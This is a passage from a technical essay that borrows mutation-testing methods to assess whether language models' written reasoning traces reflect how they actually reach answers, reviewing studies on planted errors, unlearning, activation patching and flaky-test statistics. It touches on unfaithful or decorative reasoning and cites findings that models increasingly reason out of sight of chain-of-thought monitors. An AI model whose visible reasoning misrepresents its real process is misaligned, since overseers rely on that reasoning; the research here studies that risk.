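Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on harder material, while the DeepSeek model, which is trained for reasoning, seldom followed them. The edits changed numbers or signs in the school problems and verbal claims in the other two sets, which could explain some of the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic, where Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time. The figures for the hard reasoning tasks are probably too high. In a random sample of those continuations, two human annotators found that 24% followed the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, though the order of the three sets stayed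 the same.

The experiment is less informative about how the models recovered. A judge model separated open corrections from cases where the model carried on as though the error were not there. It put between 4.0% and 89.2% of the continuations that recovered in the second group, depending on which of four sets of instructions the judge received.

Models can also recover without writing any correction. Reasoning models usually write out their thinking before a separate final answer, and *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* compares the two after planting an arithmetic error in the thinking. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models left the error uncorrected in their thinking but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it in writing in fewer than 6%. In one example, whose numbers match the question about ducks and eggs,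 "3 + 4 = 6" led to a total of $20 in the thinking, but the final answer was $18. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B recovered with a written correction in 42.7% of cases and without one in 20.1%.

The silent recoveries continued when the experimenters hid the question, which is good evidence that these models were not simply ignoring their thinking and solving the problem again. However, the faulty step still shows the 3 and the 4, so a model can redo that sum from the step alone. The recoveries also continued on newly written problems, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

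Silent recovery was rare in the unedited runs, at most 1.9% of which had wrong thinking followed by a correct final answer. A model presumably finds its own mistakes hard to detect, whereas a planted error such as "3 + 4 = 6" is easy to spot. Obvious planted errors may therefore understate how much answers depend on reasoning, as hand-written sentences seemed to do in the blackmail experiments.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts? (2025)* measures recovery as the gap between a model's accuracy with and without an injected thought. A small gap could mean that the model rejected the thought, or that it never needed its thinking to answer the question.

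### Recomputation from the question or from memory

A model can ignore an edited trace if it works out the answer afresh, whereas correcting an edited step requires some attention to it. Jia and Mu's results suggest that a model can still go back to the question when forced to continue from an edited trace, although they argue otherwise. On school mathematics, Gemma reached the right answer without acknowledging the error 94.5% of the time, which they attribute to arithmetic shortcuts that don't use the edited reasoning.

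Hiding the question removes one source of information, but the model still has what it learned in training. Suppose a question asks which object best refracts light, and the trace begins "Refract means to bend light". If an experimenter deletes that sentence, the model will still have the definition from its training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) agree with Parcalabescu and Frank that editing the text measures only self-consistency between a model's outputs. They argue that researchers have to change the model itself to test whether the reasoning matches the knowledge the model stores and uses internally.

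Their method uses *unlearning*, a form of training that makes a model less likely to produce particular content. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a trace and an answer, and split the trace into sentences.
2. For each sentence, make a copy of the model and train it for five rounds to give that sentence's content words a lower probability. A penalty keeps the copy's other behaviour close to the original.
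3. Ask each copy the same question, with no trace.
4. Count the trace as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer.

Tutek and colleagues also measure each sentence's importance by how much the probability of the original answer falls after the model unlearns that sentence. If the model gave "eyeglasses" a probability of 90% before unlearning and 30% after, the sentence scores 0.6.

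The tests covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions, using only questions that each model answered the same way with and without a trace. Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average. The altered models still gave the same answers to about 95% or more of a set of other questions, and their general exam scores barely changed.

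In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer more often than planting a mistake in the text did. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, unlearning changed 44% of the answers and planted mistakes changed 18%. One would expect this if models often recover from text edits by using what they know.

Tutek and colleagues give three possible reasons why an answer might not change after unlearning: the unlearning missed the knowledge the model was using, the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or the trace was unfaithful. They therefore treat the share of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness. This bound holds only if forgetting the targeted content caused the changes, but training a model to forget one sentence can also disturb it in other ways.

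Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They repeated the procedure on LLaMA-3 with controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and in another it unlearned the original sentence with its words shuffled. On the refraction question, one of their examples, the model changed its answer after unlearning that eyeglasses refract light, and also after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

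For the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning the real steps changed 36.3% of the answers, while unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 22.1% and unlearning shuffled ones changed 24.7%. Unlearning irrelevant sentences thus produces about three-fifths of the original effect. Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control rate, which leaves 14.2 percentage points when irrelevant sentences are the control. The subtraction is imperfect because some sentences disturb a model more than others, but the original figure is clearly not a lower bound.

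The method also gives longer traces more chances to count as faithful, since one changed answer after any sentence in any round is enough. The share of changed answers rose with the number of steps, including in the controls. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between real and control sentences was much smaller. Larger models may have more ways to reach an answer, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

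Even a perfect version of this test would measure something different from what a text edit measures. The altered model answers without a reasoning trace, so the test shows whether it needs the knowledge stated in a step, not whether it uses the step when one is present. For example, a model could rely on the meaning of "refract" every time without ever using the definition it wrote in its trace.

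Recomputation may be becoming more common. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

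### Redundancy between steps

A trace can also state the same result twice. Suppose the pens trace includes "4 x 6 = 24; check: 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24". If an experimenter changes either 24 to 26, the model can use the other one. Both edits survive, although the model may be taking the product from the trace every time.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a measure for this situation. Their summary of the work distinguishes two ways a step can contribute to the answer. In an *AND* case, the answer needs both the step and the steps before it, so damaging either one changes the answer. In an *OR* case, either is enough, so damaging the step alone doesn't change it. A test that edits one step at a time therefore finds the AND steps but misses the OR steps.

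Their *True Thinking Score* therefore tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in them slightly altered. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives its original answer if it has to answer straight after the step. Then:

necessity = *p*(earlier steps intact, step intact) − *p*(earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = *p*(earlier steps altered, step intact) − *p*(earlier steps altered, step altered)

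score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't matter, so a step that makes the model's answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. The next table gives invented probabilities for the pens trace with its check.

| First product | Check | Probability of answering 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0.95 |
| 26 | 24 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 26 | 0.93 |
| 26 | 26 | 0.20 |

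The check's necessity is 0.02 (0.95 − 0.93), so it looks useless by that measure. But its sufficiency is 0.73 (0.93 − 0.20), and its score is about 0.38.

Software engineers call a mutant with two or more changes, like the one in the last row, a *higher-order mutant*. They have little reason to make many of these because of the coupling effect, which means that tests that kill the single changes usually kill the combination too. Researchers do have a reason to make them for redundant traces, where the single changes survive and only the combination alters the answer. Testing every pair would take many runs, since a trace of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, and a value stated three times would need a triple edit. Zhao and colleagues avoid the search by altering all the earlier steps at once. They also ask for the answer immediately, so a later restatement can't mask the effect of the edits.

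Zhao and colleagues still found many steps with almost no effect. They call steps that score 0.005 or less *decorative*. On competition mathematics problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. In a smaller model's traces on a harder set of problems, the average score was about 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

Redundancy doesn't easily explain these low scores. Some of the low-scoring steps were checks of earlier work, and altering that work led the model to a wrong answer even though the correct check was still there as a backup. Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps together, which amounts to a very high-order mutant, and accuracy stayed close to its original level. If those steps had mainly been backups for each other, deleting them together should have lowered accuracy more.

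However, the model always has the question, so a step also gets a low score if the model can recompute its content or silently correct the altered numbers. On the pens question, a model that ignores the steps and a model that corrects them would both answer 19 in all four rows of the table, and every step would score zero.

Two more tests can help separate the causes. The table shows the expected result of each test for an edit that survived on its own, provided the trace restates all the facts needed for the answer.

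| Why the first edit survived | Hide the question | Change every copy of the value |
|---|---|---|
| The model redoes the faulty sum | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| The model solves the question afresh | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| Another step contains the same value | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |

Real models will often combine these behaviours, and a model that has memorised the answer may keep it in every test.

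### Sixteen models and the word "decorative"

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), who also developed ICE, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive, solving school mathematics problems and answering medical questions. They split each trace into sentences and ran three tests. The *necessity* test removes one sentence at a time and records how often the answer changes. The *sufficiency* test keeps only one sentence and records how often the original answer returns. The *order* test shuffles the sentences.

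They combine the first two into a single score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In a six-sentence trace where removing two sentences changes the answer and one sentence is enough to recover it, necessity is 2/6, sufficiency is 1/6, and the score is about 0.28. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Reviews: necessity (%) | Reviews: sufficiency (%) | Mathematics: necessity (%) | Mathematics: sufficiency (%) |
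|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

The general-purpose models score close to zero on both tasks. Shuffling the sentences changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time on reviews and 2.5% on mathematics, compared with 91% and 84% for o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty describe the reasoning of most general-purpose models as decorative, and conclude that only models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, use their steps. They call written reasoning *scaffolding* when it greatly improves accuracy but no single step matters, as with Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics.

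All three causes of survival could produce the same low necessity. Removing a sentence leaves no error to correct, but the model can often fill the gap from the surrounding sentences. Recomputation is an even simpler explanation, because the prompts for both main tests on reviews include the review itself. A model that ignored the trace and read "very, very slow" could answer "negative" every time, which would give a necessity of 0% and a sufficiency of 100%, close to GPT-5.4's results. The sufficiency test needs a comparison with no reasoning sentences, since otherwise it may only measure whether the model can judge a film review.

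Basu and Chakraborty consider redundancy, reasoning that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity can be at most 1/*k*. From a necessity of 0.1%, they infer that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes, which they reject as absurd. But the inequality sets an upper limit of 1,000 on *k*, so it allows for a model with only two routes. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, as in the pens trace with its check, because one always remains when the other fails.

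The high scores are also questionable. In the sufficiency test on reviews, o4-mini saw the whole review and one sentence of its reasoning, and gave its original answer 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about half the time, so most of the responses probably contained no answer the scoring program could read. If the program counted those as changed answers, o4-mini would appear to need nearly every step. Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on reviews when it had to answer without reasoning. A score so far below chance looks more like a failure to produce a readable answer than evidence that the model can't function without its steps, as Basu and Chakraborty conclude.

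They had already found one such fault at the observation stage. Their program for reading answers about news topics looked for the word "world" first and picked it up from passing mentions in the reasoning. Correcting this lowered Claude's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

The low-necessity results support only the claim that deleting one sentence rarely changes these models' answers when the question and the other sentences remain available. To show that the answers don't depend on the sentences, an experimenter would also have to hide the question and remove several related sentences together.

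### Inspecting the state instead of the answer

Software engineers can avoid the masking problem by checking the program earlier. In *weak mutation*, which William Howden proposed in 1982, the tester compares the states of the original and the mutant immediately after the changed code runs. If the states differ, the mutant counts as killed, whatever happens later. Weak mutation would kill the mutant that computes a fee of 6 for an order of 21, even if rounding hid the error from the output. However, the test doesn't show whether the wrong value would ever have affected a result.

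A mutant can survive this stricter inspection too. *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (Gopinath and Görz, 2024) gives the example of a mutant that replaces `a + 1` with `a << 1`, which doubles *a*. When *a* is 1, both expressions give 2, so the state is unchanged and the mutant need not run any further. In the paper's own method, each value in the running program carries a record of what it would have been under each mutant. If *a* starts at 2, and the original code halves it while a mutant doubles it, the record might show 1 for the original and 4 for the mutant. A tester could follow such a record to see how far a difference spreads and where it disappears.

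The counterpart for language models is to examine their *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text at each layer. Any edit changes some hidden states, so a researcher has to check something more specific, such as whether the states encode 26 or 24.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did this with small arithmetic puzzles. For example, the model is given A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and has to find A, and the trace works out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. For each text position and layer, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from the hidden states. Across nine models, the best probes identified A at most 26% of the time before the trace began and at least 93% of the time during it. The models therefore didn't seem to have the answer before they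 started writing.

A probe shows only that information is present, so Kudo and colleagues also used *activation patching*. They replaced some hidden states with those from a run on a different puzzle and checked whether the model switched to that puzzle's answer. Replacing states in the trace often switched the answer, but replacing states in the question had little effect. The answer depended mainly on the most recent relevant equation. They conclude that the traces are faithful for these puzzles, which they chose because the models need to work through them in steps.

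Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, turned activation patching into an index. They run the model with and without a trace, then replace the hidden states at the trace's positions, one layer at a time, with states from the run without it. Let *T* be the resulting fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, and let *C* be the fall after replacing the same number of states at random positions outside the trace. Then:

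index = max(0, *T* − *C*) / (*T* + *C*)

If *T* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.2, the index is 0.5. The index is set to 0 when both effects are too small to measure reliably. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the index averaged over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4, and 0 for Qwen3-4B. The model trained for reasoning seems to use its trace more, although the comparison covers only 20 questions.

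An index near zero doesn't prove that a model bypassed its trace. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that a model may read the trace in an early layer and copy what it needs to other positions. Replacing the trace's states in a later layer would then have no effect. Averaging over all layers can also hide a strong effect in a few of them. Inspecting a model's internals can therefore miss dependence on the trace, as can checking only its answer.

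Information in the hidden states may also fail to affect the answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish correct traces from wrong ones. Given one of each, the probe ranked the correct trace higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only surface features of the text. Yet the models rated their confidence in the wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5 on average, and the experimenters could not use the probe's signal to fix the errors. In terms of the four stages, a sign of the error is present in the hidden state but does not spread to the output.

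Patching also suggests that text edits can change the process they are meant to measure. Kang and colleagues patched the altered digit into different layers of GPT-OSS-20B instead of editing the text. For the step they studied most closely, the model usually followed the altered digit when they patched it into layers 5 to 19, and usually kept the original result when they patched it into earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers check the text for mistakes, so an error introduced after this check isn't corrected. If they are right, a model may normally use a step but stop relying on it once someone has edited it. A hidden state in a middle layer may also carry more information than a single digit, which could explain part of the effect.

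Their results seem to conflict with those of Kudo and colleagues. Both teams used simple arithmetic, but only one found that answers consistently depended on the trace. The difference may be that GPT-OSS-20B can add two three-digit numbers without written steps, so it can use its own sum when a step looks wrong. In the puzzles with variables, the probes detected no sign of a finished answer before the trace began.

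## Edits that almost always change the answer

Masked changes make a mutation score too low, but a score can be too high if many of the edits would change almost any model's answer, regardless of how the model used its reasoning. Software engineers have the same problem with mutants that nearly every test kills and with redundant mutants, which add no information beyond what other mutants provide.

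### Trivial, duplicate and subsumed mutants

A *trivial mutant* is one that almost any test kills. Two mutants are *duplicates* if exactly the same tests kill them. Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, use a more general relation called *subsumption*. Given a set of tests *T*, mutant *a* subsumes mutant *b* if:

1. At least one test in *T* kills *a*.
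2. Every test in *T* that kills *a* also kills *b*.

If *K*(*a*) is the set of tests that kill *a*, the two conditions are that *K*(*a*) is not empty and that *K*(*a*) ⊆ *K*(*b*). Without the first condition, a mutant that survived every test would subsume all the others. Duplicates subsume each other.

The delivery function, for example, adds a fee of 5 to orders under 50. The table lists six of its mutants and three tests.

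| Mutant | Change | Order of 20 | Order of 80 | Order of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subtract the fee | Killed | | |
| B | Charge 6 instead of 5 | Killed | | |
| C | Replace `<` with `<=` | | | Killed |
| D | Charge the fee on every order | | Killed | Killed |
| E | Replace `<` with `>` | Killed | Killed | |
| F | Return only the fee | Killed | Killed | Killed |

F is trivial, and A and B are duplicates. A also subsumes E and F, because the only test that kills A kills them too. C subsumes D and F for the same reason. If we keep A from the duplicates and drop every mutant that another one subsumes, only A and C remain, and they form a *minimal set*. Killing A and C requires the tests with orders of 20 and 50, and those two tests kill all six mutants.

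*Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants* (Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt, 2014) showed how to find such sets efficiently, but the result is only valid for the tests used. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) distinguishes this test-based relation from true subsumption, which must hold for every possible input. For example, a mutant that raised the threshold from 50 to 51 would look like a duplicate of C in the table, but an order of 50.50 would kill the new mutant and leave C alive.

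The function's two original tests, orders of 20 and 80, kill five of the six mutants, a score of 0.83. On the minimal set of mutants, they score 0.50. The lower score better reflects that the tests never check the boundary at 50.

### How redundant mutants distort a score

Redundant mutants can also change which tests look better. In an example from Kurtz and colleagues, four tests together kill nine mutants, three of which form the minimal set. The first test alone kills seven of the nine (0.78) but only one of the minimal three (0.33). The third and fourth tests together also kill seven of the nine, but two of the minimal three. If the mutation tool had produced one more duplicate of the minimal mutant that the first test kills, the first test would lead by 0.80 to 0.70, although it would still kill only half as much of the minimal set.

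Real programs have far more redundancy than this. Kurtz and colleagues generated mutants for seven small C programs that researchers often use as a benchmark. The programs averaged about 4,850 mutants each, with a minimal set of about 41, or less than 1%. The team then built tests from roughly the five expression operators that Offutt and colleagues recommended in 1996. For every program, these tests scored above 0.90 on the full set of mutants but between 0.63 and 0.79 on the minimal set.

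In a simulation with 50 redundant mutants for every one in the minimal set, a tester needed only about 20% more tests, because one test usually kills many mutants. The redundancy adds so little work that a tester may not notice it until it distorts the score. Enabling more operators can raise a score without improving the tests, according to *less is more*, a post on the blog of Pitest, a mutation testing tool for Java.

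In *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment*, Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016) estimated that redundant mutants have a more than 60% chance of compromising the conclusions of an arbitrary experiment. In *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) tested methods that reorder tests to find faults sooner, using both mutants and 357 real faults from five Java programs. The methods performed about 20% better on mutants than on real faults. After Luo and colleagues removed trivial and subsumed mutants, the methods performed about 3% worse on mutants.

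The ordinary mutation score can still be useful. When Zhang et al. used real faults to evaluate several measures of test quality, the two best were this score and the score on subsuming mutants.

A minimal set also discards some information. In the delivery example, the order of 20 alone scores 0.50 on the minimal set, and adding the order of 80 doesn't raise the score, even though it kills mutant D. Some of the discarded mutants are closely tied to real faults. In *Mutant Quality Indicators*, Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon used 1,629 hard-to-detect faults from a programming contest to look for mutants that only fault-revealing tests can kill. Other mutants subsumed 61% of these mutants, so a minimal set would leave them out. Tests that kill the whole minimal set would also kill them, but a partial score doesn't show how many of them the tests have killed.

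### Edits that would change almost any model's answer

The most obvious trivial edit to a reasoning trace changes the line that states the answer. Suppose the pens trace reads "4 x 6 = 24; 24 - 5 = 19; the answer is 17", and the model has to answer immediately. If it answers 17, it has copied the last line, because a model that relied on the earlier steps would have kept its original answer of 19.

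This edit is therefore both trivial and equivalent, since it doesn't change the answer that the reasoning implies. A software mutant can't be both, because no test can kill an equivalent mutant. When an edit in a reasoning check is both, a changed answer is evidence that the model ignored the reasoning and followed the line below it.

Even this edit does not always change the answers of some models. For example, GPT-OSS-20B often did not copy the altered sum that Kang and colleagues gave it. Experimenters therefore have to measure how readily an edit changes the answers of the models they are testing.

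Answer-line edits can dominate a score. Suppose an experimenter makes 100 edits, 60 of them to the answer line. All 60 change the answer, and so do 10 of the other 40. The score is 70/100, or 0.70, but without the answer-line edits it is 10/40, or 0.25. With 20 answer-line edits and 80 others, the same model would score (20 + 20)/100, or 0.40, because its answer would still change after every answer-line edit and a quarter of the others.

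The next table adds an invented second model, which copies less and follows its steps more.

| Model | Answer-line edits that changed the answer | Other edits that changed the answer | Score with all edits | Score without answer-line edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Second | 20 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first model seems to depend more on its reasoning when all the edits are included, but the second model's score is three times as high without the answer-line edits.

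Truncation can be trivial too. Suppose a problem ends by multiplying 4,817 by 3,962, and the experimenter cuts the trace just before that step and asks for an immediate answer. Any model that can't multiply them without written working will get it wrong. This shows that the model needs to write out the multiplication, but not that it used any earlier step. In the 2023 experiments, the model answered only 28% of the AQuA algebra problems correctly without reasoning, so many early cuts would have changed its answer whatever the visible steps contained. This may partly explain why AQuA had the largest area over the curve for early answering.

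Garbling a step, for instance by replacing it with random characters, could change almost any model's answer, whether or not the model had used that step. Comparing the effect with that of random damage elsewhere in the trace, as in ICE, would help show whether the step itself mattered.

Edits to reasoning traces can duplicate each other. If a program changes "4 x 6 = 24" to 26, then to 27 and then to 28, a model that accepts one wrong product will probably accept all three. Counting them separately gives that step three times the weight of a step edited once. To find subsumed edits, an experimenter could run every edit on several models and treat each model as a test. One edit subsumes another if it changes at least one model's answer, and if every model whose answer it changes also changes its answer under the other edit. The second condition would need some tolerance, because a model's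 answers can vary from one run to the next.

### Removing the steps that give the answer away

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a trace matter. They tested five reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, looking for a short selection of steps from each trace that would still lead to the correct answer. They had to deal with steps that state the answer, because one such step would be enough on its own.

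They call such lines *shortcut steps*, and remove any step that meets at least one of three criteria:

- The step alone is enough for the model to answer correctly in at least four of five attempts.
- The step contains the correct answer in the special box that models use for final answers in mathematics.
- The step announces an answer, which means that it has a phrase starting with a word such as "So", "Thus" or "The", includes "answer" or "result", and gives a value.

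Nikankin and colleagues then discard any trace whose remaining steps don't still lead to the correct answer. They also keep only problems that the model gets wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning, so the model is less likely to be solving the problem afresh.

A further requirement excludes selections that the model would be unlikely to write. It uses *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Let *P*(selection), *P*(trace) and *P*(answer) be the perplexities of the selected steps, the full trace and a bare statement of the correct answer, each following the question. Then:

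attainability = 1 − (*P*(selection) − *P*(trace)) / (*P*(answer) − *P*(trace))

If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12 and the selection 4, attainability is 1 − (4 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.8, which just meets the threshold. On a hard problem, a bare answer scores 0 because the model would assign the answer a low probability straight after the question.

To shorten each trace, they first cut it at the point where the model could already answer, then removed steps one at a time as long as the rest still met both requirements. They tried three removal orders, one based on the model's internal signals, which they used to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement, and one random. The table shows how much of the shortened trace remained at the end, as a range across the ten combinations of model and problem set.

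| Order of removal | Share of steps remaining (%) |
|---|---|
| Internal signals | 18–31 |
| Random | 22–33 |
| Gemini's judgement | 31–43 |

Nikankin and colleagues say that internal signals consistently gave the smallest selections, but random order did better in one of the ten combinations. Gemini did worse than random order in all ten. In a separate test, Gemini classified steps as important or removable with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states was at least 80% accurate. Experimenters who choose steps to edit by reading the trace may therefore misjudge which ones matter.

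The same criteria could remove answer-stating steps from a study that edits traces, but they would also remove some real reasoning. In the pens trace, "24 - 5 = 19" is enough on its own to produce the answer, so the first criterion would count the final calculation as a shortcut. The third, as worded, might also exclude "The result is 24", which states only an intermediate product. For a mutation score, it may be better to exclude only lines that state the final answer without calculating anything. The experimenter would then have to find every such line, since reasoning models often state an answer, check it and state it again.

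The filter for hard problems reduces recomputation from the question, but it also favours problems on which the model can't do the last calculation unaided, so a forced early answer is more likely to be wrong for that reason alone. Discarding traces that fail without their answer lines narrows the sample further. The resulting score applies only to hard problems whose traces contain enough working to reach the answer, and a model may use its reasoning differently on easier ones.

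### Scoring by difficulty and adding a second reader

An experimenter can also keep the easy edits and report them separately. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, define the difficulty of a fault as:

difficulty = 1 − (tests that trigger the fault / all tests)

A fault that every test triggers has a difficulty of 0. Hamidi and colleagues collected 73,785 faulty programs written by language models and removed 43,272 of them, or 59%, because almost any test would have exposed the fault.

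For reasoning traces, a group of models could replace the tests. If an edit changes the answers of nine out of ten models, its difficulty is 0.1. The experimenter could report one score for edits with a difficulty below, say, 0.2, and separate scores for harder edits. The group should exclude the model under study, because its own answers would otherwise affect which edits count as easy. This approach needs many more runs, and an edit's difficulty may change as models improve.

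Reporting only the hardest edits would distort the score in the opposite direction. Hamidi and colleagues kept only the most difficult fault for each programming task, which left 6,066 faults. Test suites built to match the full pool of tests on standard measures triggered 32% to 39% of them. That figure is low partly because the faults were chosen for being hard to trigger.

Another option is to give the edited trace to a second model that can't see the question. If the second model also answers 17 after an answer-line edit, the new answer is available from the text alone, and the first model didn't need to understand the problem to give it. But the second model would also answer 21 from "4 x 6 = 26; 26 - 5 = 21", even with no answer line, because it can follow the arithmetic. Agreement between the two models therefore doesn't show whether the first model copied the answer or followed the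 steps. The comparison is more useful after the experimenter has removed the answer lines, because it can then show which edited traces still contain all the steps needed to reach the answer and which require the model to use the question as well.

### What an easy edit can still rule out

Trivial edits are arguably still informative because they can rule out the ignorer, the imaginary reader that works only from the question. A model that changes its answer from 19 to 17 to match an edited last line has clearly read at least part of its trace. Ruling out the ignorer fits Budd and colleagues' description of mutation testing as the elimination of alternatives.

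The objection is correct, but it supports running a few easy edits as a separate check, not including them in the main score. Once several answer-line edits have shown that the model reads the trace, 50 more add almost no information, yet each raises the score as much as a change to the reasoning would. The separate check also helps interpret a low score on the harder edits. A model that copies a false last line but rarely reacts to false steps is reading the trace selectively, while one that reacts to neither might be ignoring the trace or correcting it.

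An edit can change the answer even if the model doesn't use the reasoning in the trace. For example, if random characters in the trace make the model answer 12, they may have disrupted a calculation it was doing from the question alone. An answer of 17 must have come from the edited line, but it shows only how the model treats a finished trace, not how it reached its original answer.

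## Deciding that an answer has changed

A mutation score counts the edits that change an answer, but a language model's answer can also change without an edit. Models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, so two runs from the same trace can end differently. If the model in the pens example answers 19 the first time and 21 after an edit, the edit may not have caused the change.

### Flaky tests

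*What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, states the assumption behind an ordinary kill, which is that the mutation caused the failure if the tests pass on the original program and fail on the mutant. *Flaky tests*, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, violate this assumption.

Suppose the test of `total(20)` needs a network connection and fails whenever the connection drops. If the connection drops while the test runs on the equivalent mutant `return fee + price`, the tool records a false kill. *FlakiMe* (2019) equates the probability of such a false kill with the probability that the test flakes.

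Shi, Bell and Marinov (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Flaky Tests on Mutation Testing*, found that mutation scores varied by four percentage points on average between repeated runs, and that 9% of mutant-test pairs had an unknown status. Rerunning selected tests reduced the number of mutants with an unknown status by 79.4%.

Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues found that mutations can make tests flaky, so checking that the tests are stable on the original program is not enough. Similarly, editing a reasoning trace might make a model's answers more variable without pushing them towards any particular new answer.

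### Kills as statistical differences

Neural networks have a similar problem because training is partly random. Two networks trained on the same data with the same program will make somewhat different mistakes, so a mutant network can differ from the original by chance. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, therefore defined a kill statistically:

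1. Train the original network and the mutant many times each.
2. Measure the accuracy of every trained copy on the test set.
3. Count the mutant as killed if the two groups differ with a *p-value* below 0.05 and an *effect size* of at least 0.2.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the mutation had no effect. The effect size, *Cohen's d*, is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. If the averages are 90% and 89% and each group's standard deviation is 2 points, *d* is 0.5.

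Jahangirova and Tonella compared this statistical rule with a simpler one that counts any large enough drop in accuracy as a kill. An image classifier trained with 5% of its data missing was killed under the statistical rule. Under the simpler rule, it was killed in 64% of individual runs with a threshold of 1% and in 16% with a threshold of 5%, so the result depended on which run the tester looked at.

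*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021), a mutation tool based on real faults, raised the minimum effect size to 0.5 and trained 20 copies of each network. The higher threshold makes little difference with so few copies, since a standard t-test on two groups of 20 reaches significance only when the effect size, *d*, is at least about 0.64. With five copies of each, *d* has to be almost 1.5. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the same thresholds to a dialogue system using five copies. Only 22 of 146 mutants counted as killed by the test data, and some of the others may have survived because there were too few copies.

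Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how stable DeepCrime's results are. They trained 200 copies of a digit-recognition network on all its data, and 200 more with each of five amounts of data deleted. They then repeatedly drew 20 copies from each of two groups and applied DeepCrime's rule. The table shows how often the rule recorded a kill.

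| Training data deleted (%) | Comparisons that recorded a kill (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 9 | 45 |
| 12 | 47 |
| 19 | 85 |
| 31 | 100 |

The 6% in the first row is close to the 5% false alarm rate that a threshold of 0.05 allows by design, though Tambon and colleagues consider it a serious flaw because the rule classified unmutated networks as mutants. The middle rows are more troubling, since two testers with equally good methods could easily reach opposite verdicts. In DeepCrime's own set of trained networks, the mutant with 9% of its data deleted was killed and the one with 12% deleted survived.

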